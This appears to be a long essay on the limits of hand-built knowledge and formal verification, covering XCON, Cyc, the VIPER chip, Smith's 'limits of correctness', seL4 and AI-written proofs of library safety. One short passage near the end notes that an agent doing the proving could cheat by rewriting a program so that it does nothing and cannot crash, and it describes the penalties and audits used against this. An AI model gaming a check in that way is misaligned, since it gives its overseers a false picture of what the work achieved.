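The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large computer manufacturer, did use its expert system, and learned how much upkeep one needs. DEC's customers chose from many components, and their orders often left out essential parts or combined incompatible ones. In *The Formative Years*, John McDermott describes the program he built to deal with this. (He is not the Drew McDermott of the Yale shooting problem.) The program, first called R1 and later XCON, corrected each order and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. DEC's factories used it regularly from January 1980. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders, reached an accuracy of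 95 to 98%, and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

XCON also kept growing. Polit, in *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, reports that it had about 750 rules on delivery in 1980, about 1,000 when DEC's own staff took over its maintenance, and 2,500 a few years later. By 1987 it had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987). That is about twelve rules every working day. Wright (1993) similarly reports DEC's estimate that 40 to 50% of the program's product knowledge changed each year.

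XCON still performed well in 1987, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language designed to make maintenance easier. Maintainers also needed special training. DEC's engineers had needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon University, before they could maintain XCON themselves. DEC later set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system.

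These conditions favoured knowledge written by hand. DEC decided which products to sell, so it could know in advance when a rule would become false. But a model of a hospital or a power grid depends on many changes that nobody reports to the modeller. DEC could also tolerate a few wrong orders in every hundred, but a verifier that relies on an outdated rule may prove an action safe when it no longer is.

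### Brittleness

Expert systems could fail absurdly on cases their authors had not anticipated. Lenat liked to cite a skin-disease program that is given a description of a rusty old car and diagnoses measles, and a program that approves a car loan for a teenager who claims to have worked at the same job for twenty years. The rules in these programs work as intended, but nobody had thought to write down that cars don't catch measles or that people don't start work before they are born.

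McCarthy told MYCIN that a sample had come from the amniotic fluid of a male patient, and MYCIN accepted it. MYCIN had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, which kept it from asking pointless questions, but evidently nothing in it connected amniotic fluid with pregnancy. Its builders admitted that they knew of no safeguard against a malicious or ignorant user. They advised using their method only for problems in a "closed world", where a reasonably small vocabulary can describe everything that might come up.

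This kind of failure is dangerous because the wrong answer looks just like a right one. The skin program doesn't report that its rules don't cover cars. A doctor given the same description would fall back on general knowledge and ask whether it was a joke. Lenat concluded that expert systems were brittle because they lacked general knowledge, and that the cure was to give it to them.

### Cyc

Lenat had reached a similar conclusion from his own earlier work. The Automated Mathematician, his doctoral project of 1976, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It rediscovered the prime numbers, although Lenat had to recognise and name them. It then stopped finding interesting concepts and kept returning to elementary arithmetic. Its successor, EURISKO, could also invent new rules of thumb, but it too stopped making progress. Lenat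 came to believe that a program needs an enormous stock of knowledge before it can keep learning without help.

In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc to build a stock of common-sense knowledge. He planned for his staff to enter it by hand until the program had enough knowledge to read ordinary text. It would then learn mostly by reading, and eventually by running its own experiments. The plan applied, on a far larger scale, McCarthy's old idea that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it.

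In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. According to Liu's 2025 history of the project, *Cyc*, it has taken about 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars, and has produced about 30 million assertions. The effort was nearly six times his estimate and the number of entries 120 times, though many assertions are simple facts, not rules. At about seven dollars each, the assertions weren't expensive, but the project needed a great many of them, and there was no clear point at which it would have enough.

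Cyc's staff wrote these assertions in a language called CycL, which is based on first-order logic. A simple example looks like this:

    (isa Rover Dog)
    (genls Dog Mammal)
    (implies (and (isa ?x ?a) (genls ?a ?b))
             (isa ?x ?b))

The first line states that Rover is a dog, and the second that all dogs are mammals. The third states that anything in one class is also in any class that contains the first. From these three lines, Cyc can infer that Rover is a mammal. CycL can also express sentences about other sentences, such as "one government hopes that another believes that a third is planning something."

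A well-chosen rule can replace millions of facts. A biological classification with 10,000 groups has about 50 million pairs of groups, and most pairs would need a statement such as "no mouse is a moose". Cyc can instead use the single rule that two groups have no members in common unless one is known to contain the other. But this rule turns gaps in Cyc's knowledge into false conclusions. If the staff forget to enter that mice are rodents, Cyc will infer that no mouse is a rodent.

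Nobody could keep 30 million assertions consistent with one another. Vampires exist in *Dracula*, for example, but not in the real world. Cyc's staff therefore divided its knowledge into microtheories, which are sets of assertions that share the same assumptions, such as those of a novel, a period of history or a branch of physics. Two microtheories may contradict each other, but each is supposed to be internally consistent, and a specialised one can inherit assertions from a more general one. The division also speeds up inference, because Cyc can ignore microtheories that are irrelevant to a question. But someone, or some further set of rules, has to decide which ones are irrelevant, so Dreyfus's objection applies here too.

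Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, admit that inference is much too slow in any logic that can express everything we can say in English, so most systems of this kind use a simpler one. Cyc's designers kept the expressive language for recording knowledge and added over a thousand special-purpose reasoners, each of which handles one kind of question quickly. To find out whether Rover is a mammal, for instance, a reasoner can follow stored links upwards from "dog" without applying the general rule at every step. Cyc uses slower, general methods only when no specialised one applies. Lenat and Marcus write that this lets it reason in real time, even in higher-order logic, which is more expressive still.

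### What Cyc achieved

There is little public evidence to judge this by, but Cyc did have paying users. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) describes Lucid, a company that was selling applications of Cyc. Lucid had worked with the Cleveland Clinic on a system to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type a request for patients who had bacteria after a certain heart operation, and the system was meant to find them and explain why it chose each one. For this, Lucid had to add new medical information to Cyc and build a new interface for doctors.

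Liu concludes that Cyc failed. Cycorp, the company behind it, survived for decades, at first with substantial military and intelligence funding and later on commercial work alone. But as far as Liu could discover, its products did nothing that customers couldn't get from ordinary expert systems and database software. Cyc never took part in public benchmarks, and few researchers outside the company used it. Its staff published far more about adding knowledge to Cyc than about its output. Lenat repeatedly predicted that Cyc would soon start learning for itself, but in 2025 it still showed no sign of general intelligence.

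Others have been kinder to Cyc. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, wrote after Lenat's death in 2023 that Cyc was something between a success and a failure, and that it deserved more study. Stephen Wolfram, whose own system Wolfram|Alpha answers factual questions by calculation, admired Cyc's ambition, but he thought step-by-step logical reasoning was often a roundabout way to reach answers that science lets us compute directly.

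The most detailed defence is the paper that Lenat and Marcus finished a month before Lenat died, although Lenat was not impartial about Cyc. They list sixteen abilities that a trustworthy AI should have, including explaining its answers, taking back conclusions when new information arrives, and detecting gaps in its own knowledge. They argue that language models produce plausible answers that are not necessarily correct. In one of their examples, ChatGPT answered that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. In a system like Cyc, by contrast, a person can follow an argument step by step and check where each premise came from. They conclude that a trustworthy AI will need to combine the two approaches.

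The Romeo example is a weak argument now, because language models have improved a great deal since 2023. They have also learned from text most of the everyday knowledge that Cyc's staff entered by hand, which strongly supports the view that learning overtook hand-built structure. The argument about checking remains stronger, because a language model still can't trace each of its answers back to premises that a person has approved.

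*A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new general-purpose store of knowledge, with Cyc as the model for its ambition. A whole community would build it, whereas one secretive company built most of Cyc.

I think Liu is right that the original plan failed. It missed its estimate by a wide margin, and Cyc never learned to teach itself by reading. Hardly anyone outside Cycorp could have found out whether 30 million assertions made Cyc any less brittle. A fair test would have given Cyc and an ordinary expert system the same thousand unusual cases, such as rusty cars, and counted how often each gave a confident wrong answer.

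### Upkeep and unmodelled cases in a safety checker

The work of writing and maintaining knowledge by hand carries over to any world model that covers a broad part of life. Even narrow models may need heavy upkeep, since half of XCON's rules changed every year in a field that the company itself controlled. The new proposals have two advantages. A safety model can often use a bound where Cyc would have needed thousands of facts, as with the narrow main that limited the flow from every forgotten valve. Language models can also draft formal descriptions now, which saves a lot of writing. But people still have to check whether the drafts are true, and bounds go out of date. If a builder connects a second main to the tank, the old proof no longer applies, and nothing in the model will show that.

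Brittleness has different consequences in a verifier than in MYCIN. A doctor could ignore silly advice from MYCIN, but a verifier decides whether an action goes ahead. In a case that nobody modelled, it may refuse the action, which is usually safe, or approve it, which may not be. It will refuse reliably only if leaving something out of the model can never make an action easier to approve.

Suppose a hospital lets a learned program prescribe antibiotics, and a formal checker reviews each prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. The program prescribes a new drug, missing from the checker's model, to a patient with meningitis. If the checker blocks only what it can prove harmful, it will let the drug through. MYCIN did the same whenever it ignored RULE145. If the checker approves only what it can prove safe, it will block the drug. Lenat and Marcus include the underlying distinction in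 their list of abilities: being unable to conclude that something is true is different from being able to conclude that it is false.

Demanding a proof of safety isn't enough, though. An engineer who gets tired of refusals might add a rule that a drug is safe if the model lists no reason against it, which is the same kind of rule as the one about mice and moose. The checker can then prove that the new drug is safe because nobody has entered anything about it. To prevent this, the model has to treat the effects of unlisted drugs as unknown and possibly harmful, so that the proof of safety fails.

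Even this doesn't help if the strange case looks ordinary by the time it reaches the checker, which then can't refuse it as unfamiliar. The skin program received only a description of the car that included reddish spots, which fitted its rules. Similarly, the hospital's software might store "no" whenever a doctor leaves the box for meningitis blank. The checker could then prove, with valid logic, that clindamycin is suitable for a patient who has meningitis. The trusted base therefore includes whatever translates the world into the model's vocabulary.

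Refusing can also be dangerous. One of the human prescribers in the MYCIN study gave no antibiotic to a patient with meningococcal meningitis, which can kill within a day. A checker that refuses every prescription for such a patient makes the same mistake. The hospital needs a fallback already shown to be acceptable, such as a combination of drugs that covers most of the likely organisms. The county hospital's doctors did something like this with their real patients. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases and never missed a treatable organism. But in six of those eight cases, one drug or none would have been enough, and the patients risked side effects from the unnecessary drugs.

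## The VIPER chip: what a proof of correctness proves

A computer chip should be much easier to describe than a hospital, because people design every part of it and it carries out a short, fixed list of instructions. In the 1980s, researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed a microprocessor to be formally verified. They named it VIPER, for Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability, and meant it for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power stations, where a computer error could kill people.

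Companies soon advertised VIPER as a chip with a proof of correctness. Avra Cohn of Cambridge University, who did most of the proving, explained in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) why this was misleading. The proof was unfinished, and the claim would have been misleading even if someone had finished it.

### Four descriptions of one chip

The designers described VIPER at four levels:

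- The top level is a function called NEXT. It takes the contents of the memory, the program counter, three registers, a flag and a marker for whether the processor has stopped, and gives their new values after one instruction.
- The major-state level splits each instruction into a sequence of events, such as fetching the instruction and reading from memory.
- The block level describes the units of the chip, such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic unit, and how information passes between them at each tick of the clock.
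- The gate level lists the individual logic gates and the wires that join them.

The plan was to prove that each level does what the level above it requires. Together, those proofs would show that the gates carry out every instruction as NEXT specifies. NASA later paid for an independent audit of this work. In *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) examined the connection between each level and the next in turn.

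One of the designers first proved by hand that the major-state level matches the top level. Cohn then attempted the same proof in HOL, a theorem prover that builds proofs out of very small steps, and discovered that the major-state description was wrong. In that description, VIPER checked whether the previous instruction was legal when it fetched a new one. Once she had corrected the errors, the proof took her six months and over a million steps. But it covered very little of what a processor is for. Both levels used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof didn't depend on what that unit does and would have succeeded even if the unit added numbers wrongly.

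The arithmetic came in at the block level. Cohn worked out in HOL what the block description does for every kind of instruction, but she didn't prove that the results match the top level. Addition shows what was missing. Here it is with four binary digits in place of VIPER's 32:

    Top level:    1011 + 0110  →  11011 + 00110 = 100001  →  keep 0001
    Block level:  1011 + 0110  =  10001                   →  keep 0001

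The top level repeats the first digit of each number before adding, but the block level doesn't. The answers agree because extra digits on the left never affect the digits on the right. This is fairly obvious to a person, but HOL had no theory of strings of digits from which to prove it. For other instructions, the agreement was much less obvious. Money was short, so Cohn gave her results to the designers, who looked through them and found no clear mistakes.

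RSRE checked the link from blocks to gates by simulating both descriptions side by side and comparing their outputs. It saved time by leaving some inputs unspecified. If one input of an AND gate is 0, for example, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so one simulation covers two cases. RSRE used more than 6,000 such patterns and found errors that ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed. But nobody proved that the patterns covered every case. The full arithmetic unit was also too big for the method, so RSRE checked it in slices of four digits. Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified".

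### What a finished proof would have covered

More work could have closed many of these gaps. Hunt had already verified his own processor, the FM8502, using a single logic from the gates up to a programming language. His model treated resets and memory delays as unknown inputs that could come at any time, much as the engineer with the tank allowed for inflows she had not listed, and his proof held however long the memory took to respond. A real VIPER stops if its memory takes too long to respond, and an operator can reset it from outside. Both were safety features, but NEXT includes neither, so no proof that the gates match NEXT could have shown that VIPER resets properly.

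NEXT also never mentions negative numbers. It specifies which digits an addition produces, but not that those digits represent the sum of two signed numbers. A programmer who wanted to prove that a VIPER program adds −3 and 5 correctly would have had to supply that connection herself.

Other gaps would remain after any amount of proving. Cohn pointed out that logic applies only to descriptions of a chip and of its designer's intentions, not to the chip or the intentions themselves, and nobody can prove that a description is accurate. RSRE had supplied the block level partly as a diagram, and she swapped the names of two lines when she translated it into logic. HOL went on deriving plausible results from the faulty description, and she noticed the mistake much later, while looking through the description unsystematically.

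The errors she found in RSRE's descriptions, however, did not appear in the manufactured chips, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. For the same reason, the chips might have contained errors that no proof about RSRE's documents could reveal.

One advertisement for VIPER offered "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it", and another described the gate-level design as proven. Cohn wrote that people who took such statements as a guarantee against design failure could cause a catastrophe, and that the word "verified" must never give "a false sense of security". She wanted anyone who used the word to state which levels the proof connected, which behaviour it left out and what it assumed.

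In 1991, Charter Technologies, which had marketed VIPER, sued the Ministry of Defence over the claims made for the chip. Charter went into liquidation before the case was heard, so no court ruled on what a seller may call a proof. In *The fangs of the VIPER*, MacKenzie (1991) saw the controversy as a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means.

### Proofs that nobody reads

Computer scientists had been arguing about that meaning since the 1970s. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that program verification was bound to fail because it lacked the social process that makes people believe mathematical proofs. A mathematician explains a new proof to colleagues, who look for mistakes, restate it and use the theorem in their own work. This takes time and often goes wrong. A supposed proof of the four-colour theorem, published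 in 1879, stood for eleven years before anyone found the flaw. But other mathematicians do find the flaws, and a theorem that survives enough years of scrutiny and use is probably true.

They argued that nobody would do this for a proof about a program. Such proofs are enormously long and contain no interesting ideas, so nobody will read one, let alone rush to tell a friend about it. They didn't expect a machine to take over either. Even if someone built an automatic verifier, they thought, it would never accept a real program, because anything so large and complicated has mistakes in it.

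VIPER is a good test of this argument. A colleague could read the hand proof, but it was wrong. The HOL proof had over a million steps, which nobody would ever read, and the attempt to construct it exposed the errors. People who use such a proof need to trust the program that checked it, but one program can check thousands of proofs. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, therefore thought that getting the checker right would be worth a great deal of human effort. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in the safety of computer systems, later reread the 1979 paper, and in *Fetzer* (2019) he called its account of how formal proofs differ from mathematicians' proofs "pretty accurate". Machine checking greatly weakens the 1979 paper's conclusion, because nobody has to read the proof. Verified operating-system kernels have since disproved the prediction that no verifier would ever accept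 a real system.

But the swapped lines were an error in what HOL was given to reason about, and only a person could notice that. So people still have to read the specification and the model, discuss them and look for faults. De Millo and colleagues had argued that someone has to turn an informal wish into a formal specification, and that this step can't itself be formal. They also noted that real specifications are long. The French national railway's payroll, for example, used more than 3,000 rates of pay.

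They also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which a system fails worse the more firmly its designers believe it can't fail. The designers of Euclid, a programming language for verified programs, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors, because verified programs were not supposed to have any. Whatever the advertisements claimed, VIPER's designers did plan for errors. They made the chip stop when it detected one, and a later version could run in pairs that halted if the two chips disagreed.

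The 1979 paper still annoys people. Richard Lipton, one of its authors, reports in *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019) that a colleague of the editor who was reprinting it objected to its "polemical overreach". Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper that named Guaranteed Safe AI, has claimed that the 1979 paper set computer science back by decades. It may well have put some people off verification, but the history of VIPER suggests there were bigger obstacles. RSRE took up hardware verification only four years after the paper appeared, with the ministry's support, and Cohn stopped for lack of resources and a theory of digit strings. McCarthy, who rejected the paper's conclusions, blamed the slow progress on poor ways of writing specifications and weak tools for constructing proofs.

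### Programs and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that one can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but deduction alone can't establish what a program running on a computer will do, because that depends on physical cause and effect. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was impossible even in theory.

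VIPER's project leader, John Kershaw, accepted this. In his foreword to the NASA audit he wrote that chips wear out and break down, and that strictly speaking nobody can claim to have proved a physical device correct. His team had put almost as much effort into guarding against breakdowns as into getting the design right.

Lawrence Paulson, a Cambridge computer scientist who works on theorem provers, replies to Fetzer in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) that physicists also prove theorems about mathematical models and then use them to predict eclipses. In his view, Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. Some people did think this. McCarthy described the goal of program verification as eliminating the need to test a program on cases, although he also listed several ways a verified program could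 still go wrong, beginning with machine failure.

Hardly anyone would disagree with Fetzer's (1990) practical advice that formal assessment alone is acceptable for a Nintendo game, where mistakes are minor, but not for a machine that gives radiation therapy. But a radiation machine needs proof as well as testing, because testing alone easily misses rare faults. Paulson compares this to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

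### The rising moon

On October 5, 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who assessed the threat did not believe it, because the system was new, international tension was fairly low, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon, which its designers had not allowed for.

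Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, told this story to a congress of physicians against nuclear war. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, asked whether a proof of the warning system's correctness would have prevented the false alarm, and answered that it would not. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A computer acts on descriptions of the world, and every description depends on a model, which picks out some features and ignores the rest.
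2. A model has to leave things out, since nobody could reason about everything at once.
3. The specification and the program both use the terms of the model. A proof of correctness shows that any system that obeys the program satisfies the specification.
4. The proof therefore connects two descriptions. It doesn't show that the model fits the world, and there is no general theory of how models fit the world.
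5. The computer's actions, however, take place in the world, with everything that the model ignores.
6. So a system with a proof of correctness can still do something disastrous.

Smith thought "correctness" was the wrong word for this and proposed "relative consistency". He also showed how a specification can fail to capture what its author intended, even in pure mathematics. Suppose a program has to split a number C into factors A and B, and the specification requires only that A × B = C. Given 14, the program may return 1 and 14. If the author then rules out 1 as a factor, the program may return −1 and −14.

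A simplified, invented radar shows how an alarm like the one at Thule could occur despite a valid proof. The radar sends a pulse every 0.04 seconds and treats each echo as a reflection of the latest pulse. In that time a pulse can reach an object 6,000 kilometres away and return. If every object in the model is nearer than that, an engineer can prove that the radar always reports the right distance. But when the moon rises, 387,000 kilometres away, its echo takes 2.58 seconds to return. By then the radar has sent another 64 pulses, the last one 0.02 seconds earlier, so it reports an object 3,000 kilometres away.

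Smith saw no reason to think that a formal specification and proof would have revealed the problem with the moon. But that depends on the model. If the engineer's model allows objects at any distance, her proof fails, because an echo that arrives 0.02 seconds after a pulse could come from 3,000 kilometres away, or 9,000, or 387,000. She learns that distant objects can appear close, even if she never thought of the moon. One remedy is to change the interval between pulses to 0.041 seconds for a few seconds at a time. A missile at 3,000 kilometres will still appear at 3,000, but the moon's apparent distance will change to about 5,700.

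The wider model is better, but it also leaves things out. For instance, it assumes that every signal the radar receives is an echo of its own pulses, and an enemy with a transmitter could make that false. Smith's argument applies to this model and to any model that replaces it, but he didn't show that all models are equally doubtful.

### Evidence that a model fits the world

Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, argued against Smith that we can recognise a bad model only by comparing it with the world, so we must have some access to the world apart from the model. Ladkin also thought that some specifications, such as one for a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, need no approximate model. For hardware, he suggested proving the weaker statement that either the system does what it should or the hardware has failed. This is still useful because anyone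 who sees the system misbehave knows to call a hardware engineer rather than the programmers. But he agreed with Smith that the requirements are the weak point for most systems that act in the world.

McCarthy proposed writing two specifications for any program that interacts with the world. His example was a program that directs aircraft landings. The first specification concerns only what the program receives and sends. For example, the program must not clear an aeroplane to land until it has received a report that the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program satisfies this specification is a purely mathematical question. The second specification is that the aeroplanes land safely. To conclude that a program meeting the first specification also meets the second, one has to assume that the sensors work, that pilots obey, and that no aeroplane uses the runway without contacting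 the program. One can prove this step too, given a theory of pilots and aeroplanes, but that theory is open to the same doubts as any other applied mathematics.

That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Smith's argument makes verification pointless, since bridge engineers also rely on models they can't prove. But aviation also supports Smith's view of where the danger lies. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that a system meets its safety requirements. The failures have come from the requirements or from the hazard analysis behind them. In the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for instance, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor measuring the wing's angle to the airflow. Aircraft makers verify mostly by code review and testing, with very little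 formal proof, so in aviation formal proof would mainly strengthen the step that already works best. Learned systems are different, because nobody understands their inner workings well enough to verify them in the usual way.

One part of Smith's argument survives. The link between a model and the world rests on evidence, which can be strong or weak. The evidence can be very strong for a chip, because a manufacturer can test each one and throw away those that don't behave as the model predicts. RSRE also paid for a second, independent gate-level design of VIPER in a different technology, to guard against faults in the design software and the manufacturing process. Bloomfield and Rushby add that engineers often change the world to suit the model, for example by making all the parts of a system keep to a common clock. The designers of the warning system couldn't change the sky over Greenland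 to suit their model. They had to find out what was up there, with no list to check the model against.

Someone who writes a world model for an AI system may be in either position, depending on whether the system controls a chip factory or advises the public. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps and find that the Guaranteed Safe AI paper explicitly addresses only three: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements, and verifying that the system meets them. The missing steps include searching for hazards and checking that the requirements deal with all of them, which is when someone would have had to identify the moon as a hazard.

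## Verified software, from seL4 to proofs written by AI

Programs are easier to prove things about than chips. An engineer verifying a chip first has to describe the silicon, but source code and the machine instructions compiled from it are already formal texts. Only the processor and the outside world still need a model. Formal verification has had its greatest successes with software, but for decades they were rare because each proof took experts years. In 2026, language models began to write such proofs in weeks.

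### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine. It decides which program runs next, which memory each program may use and how programs exchange messages. An attacker who finds a bug in it can therefore often take over the whole machine. A microkernel does only these jobs and leaves the rest, such as file storage, to programs with fewer privileges. In 2009, researchers at NICTA, an Australian research centre, finished a machine-checked proof that their microkernel, seL4, behaves as its specification requires.

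The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and its proof has 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof for every line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Writing the kernel took about two person-years and verifying it took about twenty, according to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026). During verification, the seL4 team found more than a hundred bugs that earlier testing had missed.

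Like VIPER's designers, they worked with several descriptions of one object:

- The abstract specification defines what each request to the kernel does, but not how.
- The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The group generated it from a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematics.
- The C code is what a compiler turns into the running kernel.

The scheduler, which chooses the next thread (a running sequence of instructions), shows how they differ:

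    Abstract:    pick any thread that is ready to run, or stay idle
    Executable:  search the queues from highest priority to lowest
                 and pick the first thread that is ready
    C:           do the same search with arrays, pointers and machine words

The proof shows that each description refines the one above it, meaning that the higher one allows everything the lower one can do. The researchers first defined which states of the C program correspond to which states of the specification. They then proved that the two start in corresponding states, and that whenever the C program takes a step, the specification allows one that keeps their states in correspondence. By induction, this covers runs of any length.

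The abstract specification is therefore an overapproximation of the kernel. It allows a scheduler that picks threads at random, which the real one never does. Anything true of every run that the specification allows is also true of the C code, but nobody can use this specification to prove that urgent threads run first. A scheduler that is free to choose could also base its choice on a secret and so leak it, so the group had to remove such freedom from the specification before it could prove that the kernel keeps secrets.

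The proof shows that the kernel never writes past the end of a buffer, follows a null pointer or gets stuck in an endless loop. By 2013, further proofs had shown that programs can't read or change memory without permission. Another showed that the machine code for one kind of ARM processor does the same as the C code, so the compiler no longer had to be trusted.

The original proof assumed that the compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code and the code that starts the machine were correct. It also assumed that the hardware behaved as described, including its caches, which hold copies of recently used memory. The secrecy proof did not cover timing, so it offered no protection against the Spectre and Meltdown attacks. In these attacks, which researchers published in January 2018, a program works out secrets from how long a processor takes to read memory.

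Still, this list of assumptions is short and changes slowly, and engineers can test each item. MYCIN's builders could not have written such a list for medicine.

### Attacks on a quadcopter and a helicopter

DARPA ran its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme from 2012 to 2017 to learn whether verified software would stop real attackers. A red team of professional hackers attacked vehicles before and after researchers rebuilt the vehicles' software.

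One vehicle was a small commercial quadcopter. At the start, the red team could cut off the operator and take over the aircraft in flight. Researchers then spent eighteen months rewriting the flight software, largely in a language that rules out memory errors. They proved several properties of the whole system, including that it ignores malformed or unauthenticated messages and that every legitimate message reaches the motor controller. The red team then had the full source code and six weeks to attack the new version, and found no security flaws.

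Another was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. It ran far too much software for anyone to verify, so the engineers put seL4 on its mission computer and used the kernel to confine unverified software, such as the Linux system that ran the camera, to separate compartments. In a 2015 exercise, the red team started with control of the camera's compartment and again had six weeks, but could not break out or disrupt the rest of the system. In February 2017, the helicopter flew itself while a rogue camera program and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the safety pilot never had to touch the controls.

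The red team's six weeks without success don't prove that no attack exists, and some of the improvement may have come from replacing old code. But the contrast with the unmodified quadcopter is striking, and the red team knew more about the system than most attackers would.

The helicopter exercise also showed that a proof about a few thousand lines of code can limit the damage that millions of unverified lines can do. Engineers who can't verify a complicated component may still be able to verify the mechanism that isolates it from the rest of the system. But that mechanism blocks only what its designers specified. A hijacked camera can still send false pictures through its permitted channel, and a proof about the kernel doesn't cover physical conditions such as a gust of wind.

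### Proofs without experts

Twenty person-years of work to verify 8,700 lines of code was far more than most software projects could afford. In December 2025, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would make verification vastly cheaper. He argued that writing proofs is one of the best uses for a language model, because it doesn't matter if the model makes things up (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). The proof checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

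Theorem, a company that builds AI for verifying programs, reported in February 2026 that AI had translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean, two widely used proof-checking programs. This took about two person-days of human work, and the company estimated that it would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) describes AI-assisted proofs that 259 functions in C libraries are free of memory errors. The specifications and proofs were developed together, and people needed at most eight hours to review each of the seven cases.

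The most ambitious project was a collaboration between Theorem and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published on October 22, reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project turned existing tests into theorems, so nobody had to write specifications for the libraries by hand.

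The tests came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs to see if it crashes. To fuzz a library, its developers write a harness, a short program that passes the input to the library's functions. Lim and colleagues describe how the project turned a harness into a theorem:

1. A compiler combines the harness and the library into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor with an openly published design. It also inserts checks that make the program crash as soon as it misuses memory.
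2. Software combines this program with a formal description of RISC-V and of how Linux runs a process, and generates the theorem that the program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel, the small core that checks each step, accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library. The software generates a new theorem for the repaired program, and Claude proves that one.

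In outline, the theorem is:

    for every input smaller than 64 MB,
    every response the operating system may give
    and every layout of the program in memory:
        the program ends normally, with no memory error
        and no failed check

The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all. Some theorems also cover more than crashes. If a harness compresses the input, decompresses it and checks that the result matches, proving that the check never fails shows that the library always restores the original.

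An agent with this task could cheat by changing a program so that it does nothing and therefore can't crash. To discourage this, the project penalised repairs, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affects, and logged and audited every repair.

The project covered 239 harnesses. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, with roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The property proved is much weaker than the one seL4's researchers proved, but the length of the proof hardly matters if a machine both writes and checks it.

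Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to try. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard for its format.

In another part of the project, AI wrote an interpreter for a subset of the programming language Python, along with a proof that it follows a formal account of how Python programs behave. That account could have been wrong, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases. These tests were the evidence that the formal account matched Python's actual behavior, and they were easy to run because the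 thing being modeled was itself a program.

The guarantees don't cover multithreaded programs, programs that load other libraries while running, or faulty hardware. Inputs of 64 MB or more need a new proof. Each proof takes a lot of computing, and the project can't yet reuse proofs when two programs share a library. Most phones and servers don't use RISC-V processors, so anyone who applies the result to those devices has to trust other compilers to translate the same source code correctly.

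### When the test is too narrow

Lim and colleagues, who have worked on fuzzing for a decade, object that a harness was never meant to be a specification. They illustrate this with a small library that reads data in pieces. A program opens a stream, calls a read function as often as it likes and then closes the stream. The read function is supposed to shorten any request that goes past the end of the data, but it contains a mistake:

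    Wrong:  if length > capacity
                then length = capacity
    Right:  if length > capacity − position
                then length = capacity − position

Suppose the stream holds 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. The first read starts at position 0 and is fine. The second starts at position 40, and since 40 is less than 64, the wrong version doesn't shorten the request. The function reads up to position 80, 16 bytes past the end of the data. Attackers can use errors like this to obtain whatever lies next to the data in memory.

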